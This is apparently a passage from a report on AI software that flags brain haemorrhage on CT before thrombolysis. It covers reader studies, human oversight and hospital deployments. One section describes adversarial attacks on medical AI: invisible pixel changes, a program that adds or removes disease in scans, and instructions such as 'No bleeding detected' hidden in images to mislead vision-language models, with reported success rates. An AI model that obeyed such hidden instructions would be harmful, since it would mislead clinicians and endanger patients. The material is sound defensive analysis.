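Here *x* is the original image and *x′* is the altered one. *L* measures the software's error, ∇ₓ*L* is how that error changes with each pixel, and *ε* sets the size of the shift. Each shift has a tiny effect on the score, but the effects add up because thousands of shifts move it in the same direction.

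Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack*, applied this method to software for detecting COVID-19 on chest CT. The software was already weak, and its accuracy on scans without the disease fell from 80% to 0%. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), imperceptible changes succeeded up to about 75% of the time against a network for detecting a small insert in CT images.

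The calculation is easiest for an attacker who has a copy of the software. An attacker without one can design the change on a similar public model and hope that it also fools the hospital's product. *When Background Matters* (2026) assumes this kind of attacker, who can send the target few or no test images. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) fooled models in three areas of medicine, both with and without access to the models' internal settings. A real attacker would also have to get the altered scan into the hospital's system.

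This kind of perturbation leaves the haemorrhage visible to people, so a doctor who reads the scan properly can still find it. Under rule-out use, the haemorrhage would be missed because no doctor would read the scan that way.

### Tampering that also fools radiologists

An attacker can instead change what the scan shows. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built a program that adds or removes lung cancers in CT scans. It cuts out a small cube of the image, replaces the centre with invented tissue that fits the surroundings, adds realistic noise and pastes the cube back.

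Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered any. Each found cancer in only two to four of the 30 scans from which the program had removed it, and diagnosed cancer in at least 29 of the 30 to which the program had added it. Prize-winning cancer detection software did no better. In a second trial, the radiologists knew about the tampering but still misdiagnosed 87% of patients when the program had removed cancer from their scans and 60% when it had added cancer.

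The team also tested whether an intruder could reach the images by secretly attaching a device to a CT scanner's network connection at a working hospital. They intercepted and altered scans. The hospital did not encrypt images sent across its network, and its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encryption was not common practice.

If someone removed a haemorrhage from a scan in this way, both the software and the doctor could clear a bleeding patient for thrombolysis. Mirsky and colleagues did not test this, though they suggest that a fraudster could add a small brain haemorrhage to support an insurance claim. A large bleed would probably be harder to hide than a lung nodule because it pushes the surrounding brain out of place, but a small one might not be.

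### Written instructions hidden in images

Vision-language models interpret images and text together and answer in words. This makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the material the model receives. The haemorrhage products described so far give a score or an alert and don't follow written instructions. The risk arises if a clinician shows a scan to a general-purpose model, or if a hospital buys a reporting tool built on one.

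In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested models on 18 medical images showing cancer, including liver CTs. They added instructions to the image or the accompanying text for the model to call the organ healthy, sometimes in lettering too small or faint for a person to notice. GPT-4o's miss rate rose from 22% to 89%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 57%. Having a second copy of the model check the answer did not solve the problem. Adding instructions to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

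Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, found the same weakness in surgical video. They added the words "No bleeding detected" to clips with visible bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 77%, and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 100% to 42%. When they added the opposite message to clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL reported bleeding in nearly all of them.

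Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates may no longer apply. A hospital can easily repeat the test by adding text to a few scans. It should also include ordinary notes, since an earlier reader's comment typed onto an image, such as "no bleed", might mislead a model even when there is no attacker.

### What attackers need and what stops them

All three methods require access to the image before the software or the doctor sees it.

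| Method | What else the attacker needs | Who is misled | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible pixel changes | A copy of the software, or a similar model | Software | Signed images, a separate human reading |
| Adding or removing disease | A program trained on scans of that disease | Software and doctors | Signed images, encryption |
| Hidden instructions | Nothing more | Vision-language models | Checks for text in the image, signed images, a separate human reading |

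A scanner can sign an image by attaching a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The standard format for medical images already allows this, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital use it. Signing only helps if the receiving software checks the code, and it can't reveal changes made before the scanner signed the file. If a check fails in an emergency, the stroke team can read the images on the scanner's own screen.

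Separating the imaging network from the internet keeps many intruders out, but it does not stop an insider, an infected disc from another clinic or malware already on the network. Mirsky's program can run without an outside connection. Input checks can reject the wrong kind of scan or look for unexpected text, but they may miss a pixel change designed to be invisible.

There is a good case for giving attacks low priority. The attacks described here were all experiments, and a criminal who has broken into a hospital's network can make money more simply by locking its files and demanding a ransom. Calcium deposits and thin bleeds, by contrast, cause errors in ordinary use, and the Salzburg software was unavailable for 35 of 530 scans. The time spent testing invisible pixel changes could instead be used to collect more scans of subdural bleeds.

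Finlayson and Kohane argue that medicine is unusually exposed to attack because people can profit from altered diagnoses and medical software has technical weaknesses. The Chicago scans also show that averages can hide serious failures. That supports worst-case testing, though more with difficult natural scans than with adversarial ones. An attacker coordinates the change to every pixel, which ordinary noise doesn't do, so software that is easy to attack may still perform well on a noisy scan. It makes sense to devote most of a test set to natural difficulties and changes of equipment, and to treat tampering mainly as a security problem by testing whether the system rejects tampered files.

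### A specimen test set

The set below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It assumes that several hospitals pool their scans to test software that acts as a second reader before thrombolysis.

| Case type | Scans | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural bleeds up to 5 mm thick, half of them along the falx or tentorium | 60 | At most 3 missed |
| Older subdural bleeds that look grey or dark | 60 | At most 3 missed |
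| Small subarachnoid bleeds | 60 | At most 3 missed |
| Bleeds under 1 ml within brain tissue | 60 | At most 3 missed |
| Bleeds on scans with movement or metal streaks | 60 | At most 3 missed without a warning |
| Calcium deposits, no bleed | 60 | At most 6 false alarms |
| Fresh clot in an artery, no bleed | 60 | At most 6 false alarms |
| Tumour or recent brain surgery, no bleed | 60 | At most 6 false alarms |
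| Leaked dye, 30 with a bleed and 30 without | 60 | At most 1 missed and 3 false alarms |
| Ordinary stroke scans, each in original and altered form, half with a bleed | 200 pairs | For each kind of alteration, at most 2 bleeds lost and 5 false alarms added |
| Unsuitable, incomplete or tampered files | 60 | Every file reported as not analysed |

If the software missed three of 60 bleeds of one type, its true miss rate for that type would be below about 12%, with 95% confidence. Software with a true miss rate of 2% would pass the row 97% of the time, and software with a rate of 5% would pass about 65% of the time. For rule-out use, the test would need about 300 bleeds of each type, and the software could miss none of them.

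The version tested in Geneva would almost certainly fail on subdural bleeds. A hospital could still use such a product as a second reader, as long as it tells clinicians which bleeds the software often misses. The results for each row should therefore stay separate.

For the paired scans, the hospitals could vary slice thickness and reconstruction, then add simulated noise and streaks. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) describes how to do this without knowing how the software works. In its tests on liver and lung scans, every model was vulnerable to streaks caused by metal.

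Experts should confirm the diagnosis in difficult cases with later scans, MRI or dual-energy CT where possible. The hospitals should rerun the whole test set after each software update but withhold the scans from the manufacturer, so that developers cannot tune a new version to them.

The unusable files should include scans of other body parts, head CTs with dye, scans with missing slices or extreme movement, and signed images that someone has since altered. For each one, the software should send a "not analysed" message, with the reason, to the same screen or phone that would receive an alert, and must never display the result as negative. The system should also retry after a technical fault, as it did in Sydney after a configuration error initially kept it from processing 11 scans.

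Software can also attach a confidence score to scans that it does analyse. The newer Würzburg prototype scores each result from 50% to 100%, and the researchers found that treating every result below 60% as positive improved overall accuracy. This sends uncertain scans to a person but causes more false alarms.

A time limit should apply to the "not analysed" warning as well as the alert. If the 70-year-old woman moved too much during her scan, the doctor would receive the warning within three and a half minutes under such a limit, well before the planned injection.

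## Experiments on clinicians who read scans with the software

Manufacturers, regulators and NICE all rely on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes, and NICE requires a healthcare professional to review every scan. Their reasoning depends on five premises:

1. The clinician looks at the full scan.
2. The clinician judges it independently of the software.
3. The clinician notices when the software is wrong.
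4. The clinician has time to act on the disagreement.
5. The clinician has the authority to overrule the software.

If all five premises hold, a bleed that the software misses should rarely lead to thrombolysis. But if, as a hypothetical example, each premise held in 95 of 100 cases and the failures were unrelated, all five would hold in only about 77. Researchers have run experiments that bear on every premise, some with head CT and others with mammograms, X-rays or pathology slides.

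### Reading head CT with and without the software

*Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* (Yun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised reader study in South Korea that compared doctors' readings of stored head CTs with and without the software's output. Nine doctors read scans from 296 patients, 146 of whom had a haemorrhage. In the first round, half the scans came with a heatmap of suspected bleeding and a probability score. Four to five weeks later, the doctors read all the scans again, with the output on the other half.

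The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages. The three doctors in each group together made 438 readings of scans with haemorrhage and 450 of scans without.

| Readers | Missed, unaided | Missed, with software | False positives, unaided | False positives, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologist physicians | 32 (7.3%) | 17 (3.9%) | 40 (8.9%) | 27 (6.0%) |
| Radiologists | 32 (7.3%) | 15 (3.4%) | 16 (3.6%) | 8 (1.8%) |
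| Neuroradiologists | 10 (2.3%) | 5 (1.1%) | 11 (2.4%) | 7 (1.6%) |
| All | 74 (5.6%) | 37 (2.8%) | 67 (5.0%) | 42 (3.1%) |

The doctors missed half as many haemorrhages when they used the software. Non-radiologists using it missed fewer than radiologists without it, though they still raised more false positives. The neuroradiologists missed few haemorrhages even without the software, and their improvement could be due to chance.

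This is good evidence that the software's output can help a doctor who reads the scan properly. But the readers had no clinical information about the patients, and nearly half the scans showed blood. Yun and colleagues warn that it may be premature to apply the software directly based on an experiment.

A larger British study found a similar gain in sensitivity but a loss of specificity. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave 150 emergency head CTs to 30 readers: 15 emergency clinicians, ten general radiologists and five radiographers. When the readers used the program qER, their pooled sensitivity for haemorrhage rose from 84.6% to 91.6%. Their specificity for any critical abnormality, which also included fractures and signs of a recent ischaemic stroke, fell from 84.5% to 78.9%.

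The study's main measure, which combines sensitivity and specificity, did not change significantly for critical abnormalities overall, although it improved for haemorrhage. Every reader worked unaided first and with qER at least two weeks later, so practice may account for some of the gain. Yun's study avoided this problem by showing the software's output with half the scans in each round.

If the pooled results held for 1,000 patients with suspected stroke, and 89 of them had a haemorrhage (the same proportion as in the Geneva group described earlier), clinicians using the software would miss about 7 haemorrhages instead of 14. They would also wrongly report a critical abnormality in about 50 more patients than they would without it. Because "critical abnormality" is a broad category, only some of these false reports would affect thrombolysis, but each could cause a delay.

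The software does not always help readers. In *Development and evaluation of a deep learning-assisted diagnostic support system*, a 2026 study from Japan, five radiographers read 100 head CTs for five types of haemorrhage and for any haemorrhage. Only 5 of the 30 comparisons showed a significant improvement with the software. The study included few scans of each type, so moderate gains could have gone undetected.

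### When the software misses the finding

Overall accuracy can rise even if readers do worse on the scans that the software gets wrong, so researchers have to examine those scans separately. They also have to distinguish scans where the software raised a false alarm from scans where it failed to flag a finding that was present.

The clearest experiment on how clinicians read scans when the software misses a finding used mammograms. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten experienced breast-screening readers in the British health service. The readers assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial software. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. The median reader's sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software, or from about 10 of the 14 to 5 or 6.

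This is an especially dangerous form of automation bias, because readers missed cancers they had found earlier. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the order of the two rounds was fixed. The software was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in practice. Readers may have learned to distrust it, so the effect could be larger with software that is nearly always right.

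Eye tracking suggests one mechanism. When the software had missed a cancer, Taib's readers fixed their gaze slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 when working alone. HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* reports a 2025 experiment on 150 women's mammograms in which readers looked closely at 9.5% of the breast area with software, compared with 11.1% without it. With software, they spent longer looking at the lesions, and their overall accuracy improved. Concentrating on the marked areas is efficient if the marks are right, but it weakens the assumption that the clinician looks at the full scan.

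Clinicians may not notice this change in themselves. Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who used a haemorrhage detection tool called CINA. Only four (6.2%) agreed that they looked less carefully at scans it had labelled negative, and all four were among the 42 without specialist training in brain imaging. Taib's results suggest that such self-reports could be too optimistic.

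For head CT, there is only indirect evidence of how well doctors detect bleeds that the software misses. Yun's software missed 9 of the 146 haemorrhages at its standard threshold. Nine doctors each read those nine scans, giving 81 readings. Across all scans, they missed a haemorrhage in 37 readings when they had the software's output. Even if all 37 were readings of those nine scans, the doctors found the bleeding in the other 44 of the 81, or 54%.

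That lower limit is encouraging because it shows that doctors can find haemorrhages that the software scores as negative, but it does not show whether they would have found more without the software. The doctors also saw the heatmap and score on every scan, including those below the threshold. The software gave a probability of 46.3% for one scan with blood in the grooves on the left side of the brain. Six of the nine doctors missed this bleed when working alone, and all six found it with the software's output. A product that only sent alerts above 50% would not have alerted them to it.

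### False alarms and correct alerts that readers reject

False alarms have less consistent effects. In one of Yun's cases, dense bone caused a faint bright area near the front of the brain. Three doctors called it a haemorrhage without the software, and three more did so after the software marked it. If the patient had been a candidate for thrombolysis, six of the nine doctors would have had a mistaken reason to withhold the drug.

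On the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, the median specificity of Taib's readers rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. These were hard cases, on which most readers had already raised a false alarm unaided. The readers may have used the software's suspicion scores and taken low ones as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of ten readers wrongly marked this mammogram when working alone, but only two did so with the software.

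Readers over-rely on the software, but they also reject correct output. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied both errors in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. They asked 125 participants (radiologists, other doctors and trainees) to each judge 50 head CT cases for haemorrhage under three conditions: no software, a prediction alone, and a prediction with annotations on the image. Ignoring correct advice reduced accuracy more than following incorrect advice.

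*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports the same imbalance in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals, covering knee MRI, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and other tests. Participants neglected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points. In these experiments, the total harm from each kind of error depends on how often the software is right. If it is right on 90% of scans, readers have nine chances to reject good advice for every chance to follow bad advice. Rejecting good advice can therefore do more harm overall, even if readers are more likely to err when the software is wrong.

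A patient with a brain haemorrhage will receive thrombolysis if the clinician either trusts the software when it misses the bleed or rejects a correct alert. Warning staff only about over-reliance could reduce the first error but increase the second. It makes more sense for hospitals to ask clinicians to look at the scan again after any alert, and not to be reassured when there is none.

Clinicians may find it difficult to combine the software's predictions with their own readings. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that radiologists gave too little weight to the predictions but treated them as independent of what they saw themselves. The Geneva and Stockholm tests showed that people and software miss some of the same haemorrhages on head CT, so when a doctor sees no blood, the absence of an alert is weaker confirmation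 than it seems.

### Marks, scores and experience

Marking the suspected bleed seems to help readers accept correct advice. In Gaube and Jussupow's head CT experiment, these annotations reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy, particularly on difficult cases with haemorrhage, but did not make reading faster.

Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2024 chest X-ray experiment in which doctors trusted advice more quickly when it came with a marked location, whether or not it was correct. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with a location and 26.1% with a more general explanation. That difference is small compared with the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice itself, so the experiment is weak evidence against showing locations.

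In the US, triage software is not allowed to mark the original image, so a cleared triage product may lack the heatmap and annotations used in the head CT experiments. A study of annotated scans cannot show how well doctors will respond to an alert on a phone.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The supposed software was a simulation. It gave correct ratings for the first ten cases, to win the radiologists' trust, and then wrong ratings for 12 of the next 40.

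| Experience of readers | Correct, with right suggestion | Correct, with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers gave the right rating in fewer than half the cases. Some of the fall in accuracy reflects the loss of helpful advice, since the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than unaided reading. The ratings also allowed small errors of degree, which are not possible when deciding whether a haemorrhage is present.

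Wrong AI feedback can also mislead students. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment on X-ray reading, it lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points, both overall and among students.

These experiments tested the effect of experience in reading scans, not of training in a product's weaknesses. A short course that included thin subdural bleeds the software had missed might help, but a hospital should test its staff afterwards to see whether it worked.

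### Reading before or after seeing the output

The second premise, independent judgement, depends heavily on whether the doctor reads the scan before seeing the software's output. Seeing "no haemorrhage suspected" first may affect how the doctor searches the images, whereas a doctor who has already read the scan and recorded a finding has finished searching when the output appears.

People who read a scan before seeing the software's advice may reject good advice because they are reluctant to change their answer. In *Calibrating Reliance*, participants decided before seeing the advice and then rejected much of the good advice they received. Reading first doesn't always prevent people from being misled, either. Participants in the X-ray experiment also gave an answer first, and some then switched to a wrong one.

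For thrombolysis, there is still a strong case for doctors reading the scan before they see the software's result, because this protects against cases where the software misses a haemorrhage and no alert prompts them to look again. A protocol can counter doctors' reluctance to change their first finding by requiring a second look at the scan, or a second reader, whenever an alert contradicts it. Guarding against missed alerts this way would require a second look at nearly every scan.

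A hospital that wanted doctors to record a finding before seeing the software's result would have to withhold the alert, which typically arrives one to two minutes after the scan, at about the time the doctor opens the images. Withholding it would defeat the purpose of triage software, which is to draw attention to scans that nobody has opened. One compromise is to hide the result from a doctor who is already reading the scan and release the alert if nobody has recorded a finding within a few minutes.

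### Reading against the clock

Doctors deciding on thrombolysis have to act quickly, yet the head CT reader studies let participants work at their own pace. In Novak and colleagues' study, for example, readers had four weeks to finish 150 scans on their own computers.

The best direct test of time pressure comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without a time limit. Across 560 assessments made with AI advice, they corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of assessments. That 7% rate was the same under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

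Larger errors matter when clinicians estimate a percentage, but they have no obvious equivalent when clinicians decide whether blood is present, so the steady 7% is the more relevant result. It offers some reassurance, although the researchers had too little data for formal statistical tests.

The effort needed to correct an error may matter as much as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work. Accepting the output of haemorrhage software takes no effort, but a doctor who disagrees with it may have to call a remote radiologist, wait for an answer and explain the delay to the stroke team.

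False alarms add to readers' work. Taib's readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. Nine extra seconds would not matter before thrombolysis, but the delay from calling a specialist about an alert would. In the Danish hospital test described earlier, nearly four in five alerts were false.

### The emergency doctor at night

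The readers in these experiments only partly resemble the doctors who decide on thrombolysis at night. Novak and colleagues tested the most similar group, made up of five consultants, five registrars and five junior doctors from emergency medicine. With the software, these doctors' sensitivity for critical abnormalities rose from 81% to 88%, similar to that of radiologists working alone. This supports using the software as a second reader where an emergency doctor would otherwise read the scan alone.

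The conditions were very different from those on a night shift. The readers knew they were being tested, and had no patient to examine or family to speak to. Emergency doctors must also assess patients whose scans show metal artefacts or signs of brain surgery, but the study left out these scans, on which qER is known to be unreliable.

The biggest difference is how often a bleed appears. About half of Yun's scans showed haemorrhage and about two-thirds of Novak's showed some critical abnormality, but only 8.9% of Geneva's patients with suspected ischaemia had a haemorrhage. A doctor whose last ten stroke scans were all clear may search less carefully for blood than one who finds it on every second scan. This is more likely if the software has also been right each time.

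Researchers have good reason to include an unrealistically high proportion of missed bleeds, because these are rare in practice. The software in Geneva missed 4 bleeds in 761 scans for suspected ischaemia. At that rate, a doctor would have to read about 2,700 scans to see 14 missed bleeds, the number in Taib's experiment. At a hospital that gives thrombolysis 23 times a year, an individual doctor might never see one and so would get no practice in spotting them.

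Researchers could run a more realistic experiment by recruiting emergency doctors, giving them a clinical history and a time limit with each scan, and asking whether they would give the drug. Each doctor could read 100 scans, including ten with haemorrhages, three of which the software had missed. Sixty doctors would then make 180 decisions on scans where the software had missed a haemorrhage. Randomising the doctors to work with or without the software would show whether its output made them more likely to give the drug to a patient with a haemorrhage.

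### What jurors think about overruling the software

Most hospitals give doctors the formal authority to overrule the software, but doctors may still be afraid to do so. In Del Gaizo's survey, 21 of 65 radiologists (32.3%) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the haemorrhage tool. Only two trusted it when it conflicted with their own first impression. Some radiologists may therefore feel pressure to follow a result they do not believe.

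Their fear has some basis. In an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 US adults acted as mock jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* reports that, for the bleed, 72.9% of jurors held the radiologist liable when the software had flagged it, compared with 50.0% when the software had missed it too.

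Jurors blamed radiologists less often when they were told how often the software was wrong. When jurors learned that half of the software's alerts were false, the share who blamed a radiologist for rejecting a correct alert fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the case where both the radiologist and the software had missed the bleed, the share fell from half to one-third when researchers disclosed the false omission rate. This rate is the share of unflagged scans that contain the finding, or 100% minus the negative predictive value.

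A follow-up experiment involved almost exactly the decision a stroke team faces. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The software correctly flagged bleeding on the CT, but the radiologist saw none. The patient received t-PA (alteplase) and suffered irreversible brain damage. The share of jurors who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the alert, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the alert.

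The medical error and the injury were the same in both versions, so the 22-point difference came from how the radiologist read the scan. The experiment did not separate the effect of reading before the alert from the effect of reading twice. Either way, a doctor who reads first and looks again after an alert has a legal advantage as well as a clinical one, provided the hospital records the first finding and its time.

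In these results, a doctor who wrongly rejects an alert also faces more blame than one who misses the same bleed after the software has missed it too. This encourages caution about alerts, which protects bleeding patients, but does little to encourage a careful search when no alert appears. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that doctors' defensiveness harms patients through extra tests and anxiety. In stroke care, it could also lead doctors to withhold thrombolysis because of alerts they believe to be false, which could leave patients permanently disabled.

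The experiments did not test a case in which a patient was disabled because a doctor believed a false alarm, so they cannot show whether jurors would punish that error as severely. They also did not test a case in which an emergency doctor relied on the software because no radiologist was available. Participants answered a question about a written case, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. The results are better evidence of which circumstances increase blame than of how often a doctor would lose in court.

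### What effective oversight would require

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for deciding whether human oversight of an AI system can work. The framework draws on psychology, law and computer science, and an appendix applies it to head CT. It is a planning tool, and the researchers have not tested whether hospitals that use it have fewer accidents.

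It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention, with five preconditions between them. The right-hand column below applies each to thrombolysis.

| Precondition | What it would mean before thrombolysis |
|---|---|
| Information is available | The screen shows whether the analysis is complete, still running or has failed, and staff know which bleeds the software often misses |
| The overseer detects the relevant signs | Someone opens the full images on a proper viewer for every patient, with or without an alert |
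| The overseer interprets them correctly | That person can read a head CT competently without the software |
| The overseer is able to act | That person may give or withhold the drug against the software's result, and knows that the hospital will support a reasoned decision |
| The intervention is feasible | A second opinion can arrive before the planned injection |

Errors are especially hard to detect when the software misses a bleed, known as false silence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. After a false alarm, the doctor can look at the suspect area and find no blood, but a missed bleed gives no cue outside the scan itself. The appendix lists "unwarranted reassurance" as a risk when users rely on AI triage. Confidence scores and heatmaps may help with borderline cases, but if the software has given a bleed a score near zero,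 only a competent reading of the images will reveal it.

The head CT appendix assigns oversight of individual cases to reporting radiologists who have expertise in head CT and understand how the software fails. In a small hospital at night, the emergency doctor may be both the software's user and its only overseer. The framework allows one person to hold both roles, but the doctor still needs the skills for each. Regular use could also erode those skills, since people who rely on AI get less practice working without it.

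The doctor at the bedside cannot see some errors. Five missed subdural bleeds in a month may mean that an update has made the software worse, but any one of them looks like bad luck. The framework therefore adds a second group of overseers, including senior radiologists and safety staff, who examine results across many patients and can suspend the software. A third group, including regulators and compliance officers, checks that hospitals and manufacturers meet their legal duties, but neither group can help a patient who is due to receive the drug in half an hour.

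Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The emergency doctor would be in this position if the hospital's protocol required an independent review of the scan but the doctor could not read it reliably. The 70-year-old woman's scan finished at 21:33 and her injection was due at 22:04, which leaves time for a remote specialist to read the scan if the hospital has arranged this in advance. Without such an arrangement, the doctor has no sound basis for overruling the software, whether or not it raises an alert.

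## Studies of the software in live hospital use

Studies in which clinicians see the alerts while caring for patients can measure whether reports and treatments come sooner. Most have compared a period before a hospital switched the software on with a period afterwards. This design needs few resources, but the effects of other changes between the two periods, such as new staffing or a pandemic, can be mistaken for effects of the software.

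### Two hospitals with pop-up alerts

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) covered 9,954 head CTs at one US centre in 2021. From May to June, radiologists read scans without the software. From late September to early December, they used Aidoc's software, which showed a pop-up when it detected possible bleeding. A panel reviewed every scan where the radiologist's report differed from the software's result, and some of the others.

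| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 3,716 | 6,238 |
| Haemorrhages | 735 | 1,368 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Mean time to report a haemorrhage | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant, and specificity was higher without the software. The percentages imply that radiologists wrongly reported blood on about 2 in every 1,000 clear scans without the software and about 7 with it. In a stroke patient, that error could lead doctors to withhold thrombolysis. The study cannot prove that the alerts caused the extra errors, because the two phases covered different patients and different months.

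The radiologists had little room to improve because they missed only 1.4% of haemorrhages unaided. All were neuroradiologists or emergency radiologists, and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* reports that the result was similar for both groups. The study is therefore good evidence about departments with specialist readers, but weak evidence about hospitals where an emergency doctor reads the scan alone.

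A Swiss university hospital introduced software from the same company in November 2019. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,433 scans from the year before with 3,017 from the year after. In the later group, the software found 87.2% of haemorrhages overall but only 74 of 107 subdural haemorrhages (69.2%). The final radiology report was the reference standard, so these figures leave out haemorrhages that both the software and the radiologists missed.

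The average time to tell the emergency department about a haemorrhage fell from 70 minutes (confidence interval 54 to 85) to 63 minutes (55 to 71). The intervals overlap so much that there may have been no change. The time to consult another specialty, a step closer to treatment, hardly changed, from 166 to 163 minutes.

The largest change was among patients without a haemorrhage, whose average time in the emergency department during working hours fell from 205 to 167 minutes. The pandemic began partway through the second year and may explain some of this fall. If the software explains it, staff were probably treating the absence of an alert as reassurance. Seyam and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security".

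The death rate among patients with haemorrhage stayed about the same in the Swiss study, at 16.4% before and 16.8% after. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage saves lives* describes a more favourable comparison at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which had been a test site for Aidoc since 2016. That comparison was between patients from 2017 and patients from 2019, so other improvements in emergency care may have contributed to the difference.

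### Singapore's figures and a common misreading

*With AI tool, SGH detects brain bleeding from CT scans* (Yap, 2026) reports that Singapore General Hospital's iScreen software takes about six minutes to analyse a scan, while radiologists need 30 minutes to an hour for urgent cases. The hospital texts alerts to both the neuroradiologist and the doctor treating the patient. On 3,475 scans from November and December 2025, the software's sensitivity was 93.1%. With the software, the share of haemorrhages that took more than an hour to report fell from 14.6% to 5%.

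The newspaper article wrongly states, based on the sensitivity, that 6.9% of flagged cases were false alarms. Sensitivity is measured only on scans that show bleeding, so the 6.9% are haemorrhages that the software missed. About 10% of the hospital's head CTs show bleeding, so the 3,475 scans would include about 350 haemorrhages. The software would have missed about 24 of these, or nearly three a week.

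The share of alerts that are false also depends on specificity, which the article does not report. At a hypothetical specificity of 95%, about 156 scans without haemorrhage would have triggered an alert, roughly a third of all alerts.

On the Singapore display, flagged scans carry the label "ICH positive" and other scans show no reading, so nothing marks the bleeds the software misses. A reader who mistakes the 6.9% for false alarms will wrongly think the software errs on the side of caution.

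The drop in slow reports is encouraging because it is based on when radiologists reported the bleeding rather than when the software finished. But the hospital helped develop the software, and the figure covers only patients who had bleeding. Patients being considered for thrombolysis need quick confirmation that they have no bleeding, and their scans could wait longer if radiologists read every flagged scan first.

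### Why some hospitals save time and others do not

Alerts save the most time where scans would otherwise wait longest. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compared how soon radiologists at an academic medical centre opened scans that Aidoc's software had flagged and scans it had not flagged.

| Patients | Median wait, unflagged | Median wait, flagged |
|---|---|---|
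| Outpatients | 326 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Inpatients | 298 minutes | 298 minutes |
| Emergency patients | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |

*Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes another hospital where the median time to report flagged non-urgent scans fell from 512 to 19 minutes. Candidates for thrombolysis are emergency patients, so they have the least to gain from reordering the queue. They could gain more where emergency scans do wait. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite average delays of about four hours outside working hours.

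The form of the alert also affects reporting times. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, tried three forms at one academic practice: a pop-up on a side monitor, a mark beside the scan in the worklist, and a worklist reordered to put flagged scans first. Reordering shortened the time to report haemorrhages. Seyam and colleagues cite this result to explain why their pop-ups did little to shorten reporting times. Savage and colleagues also used pop-ups.

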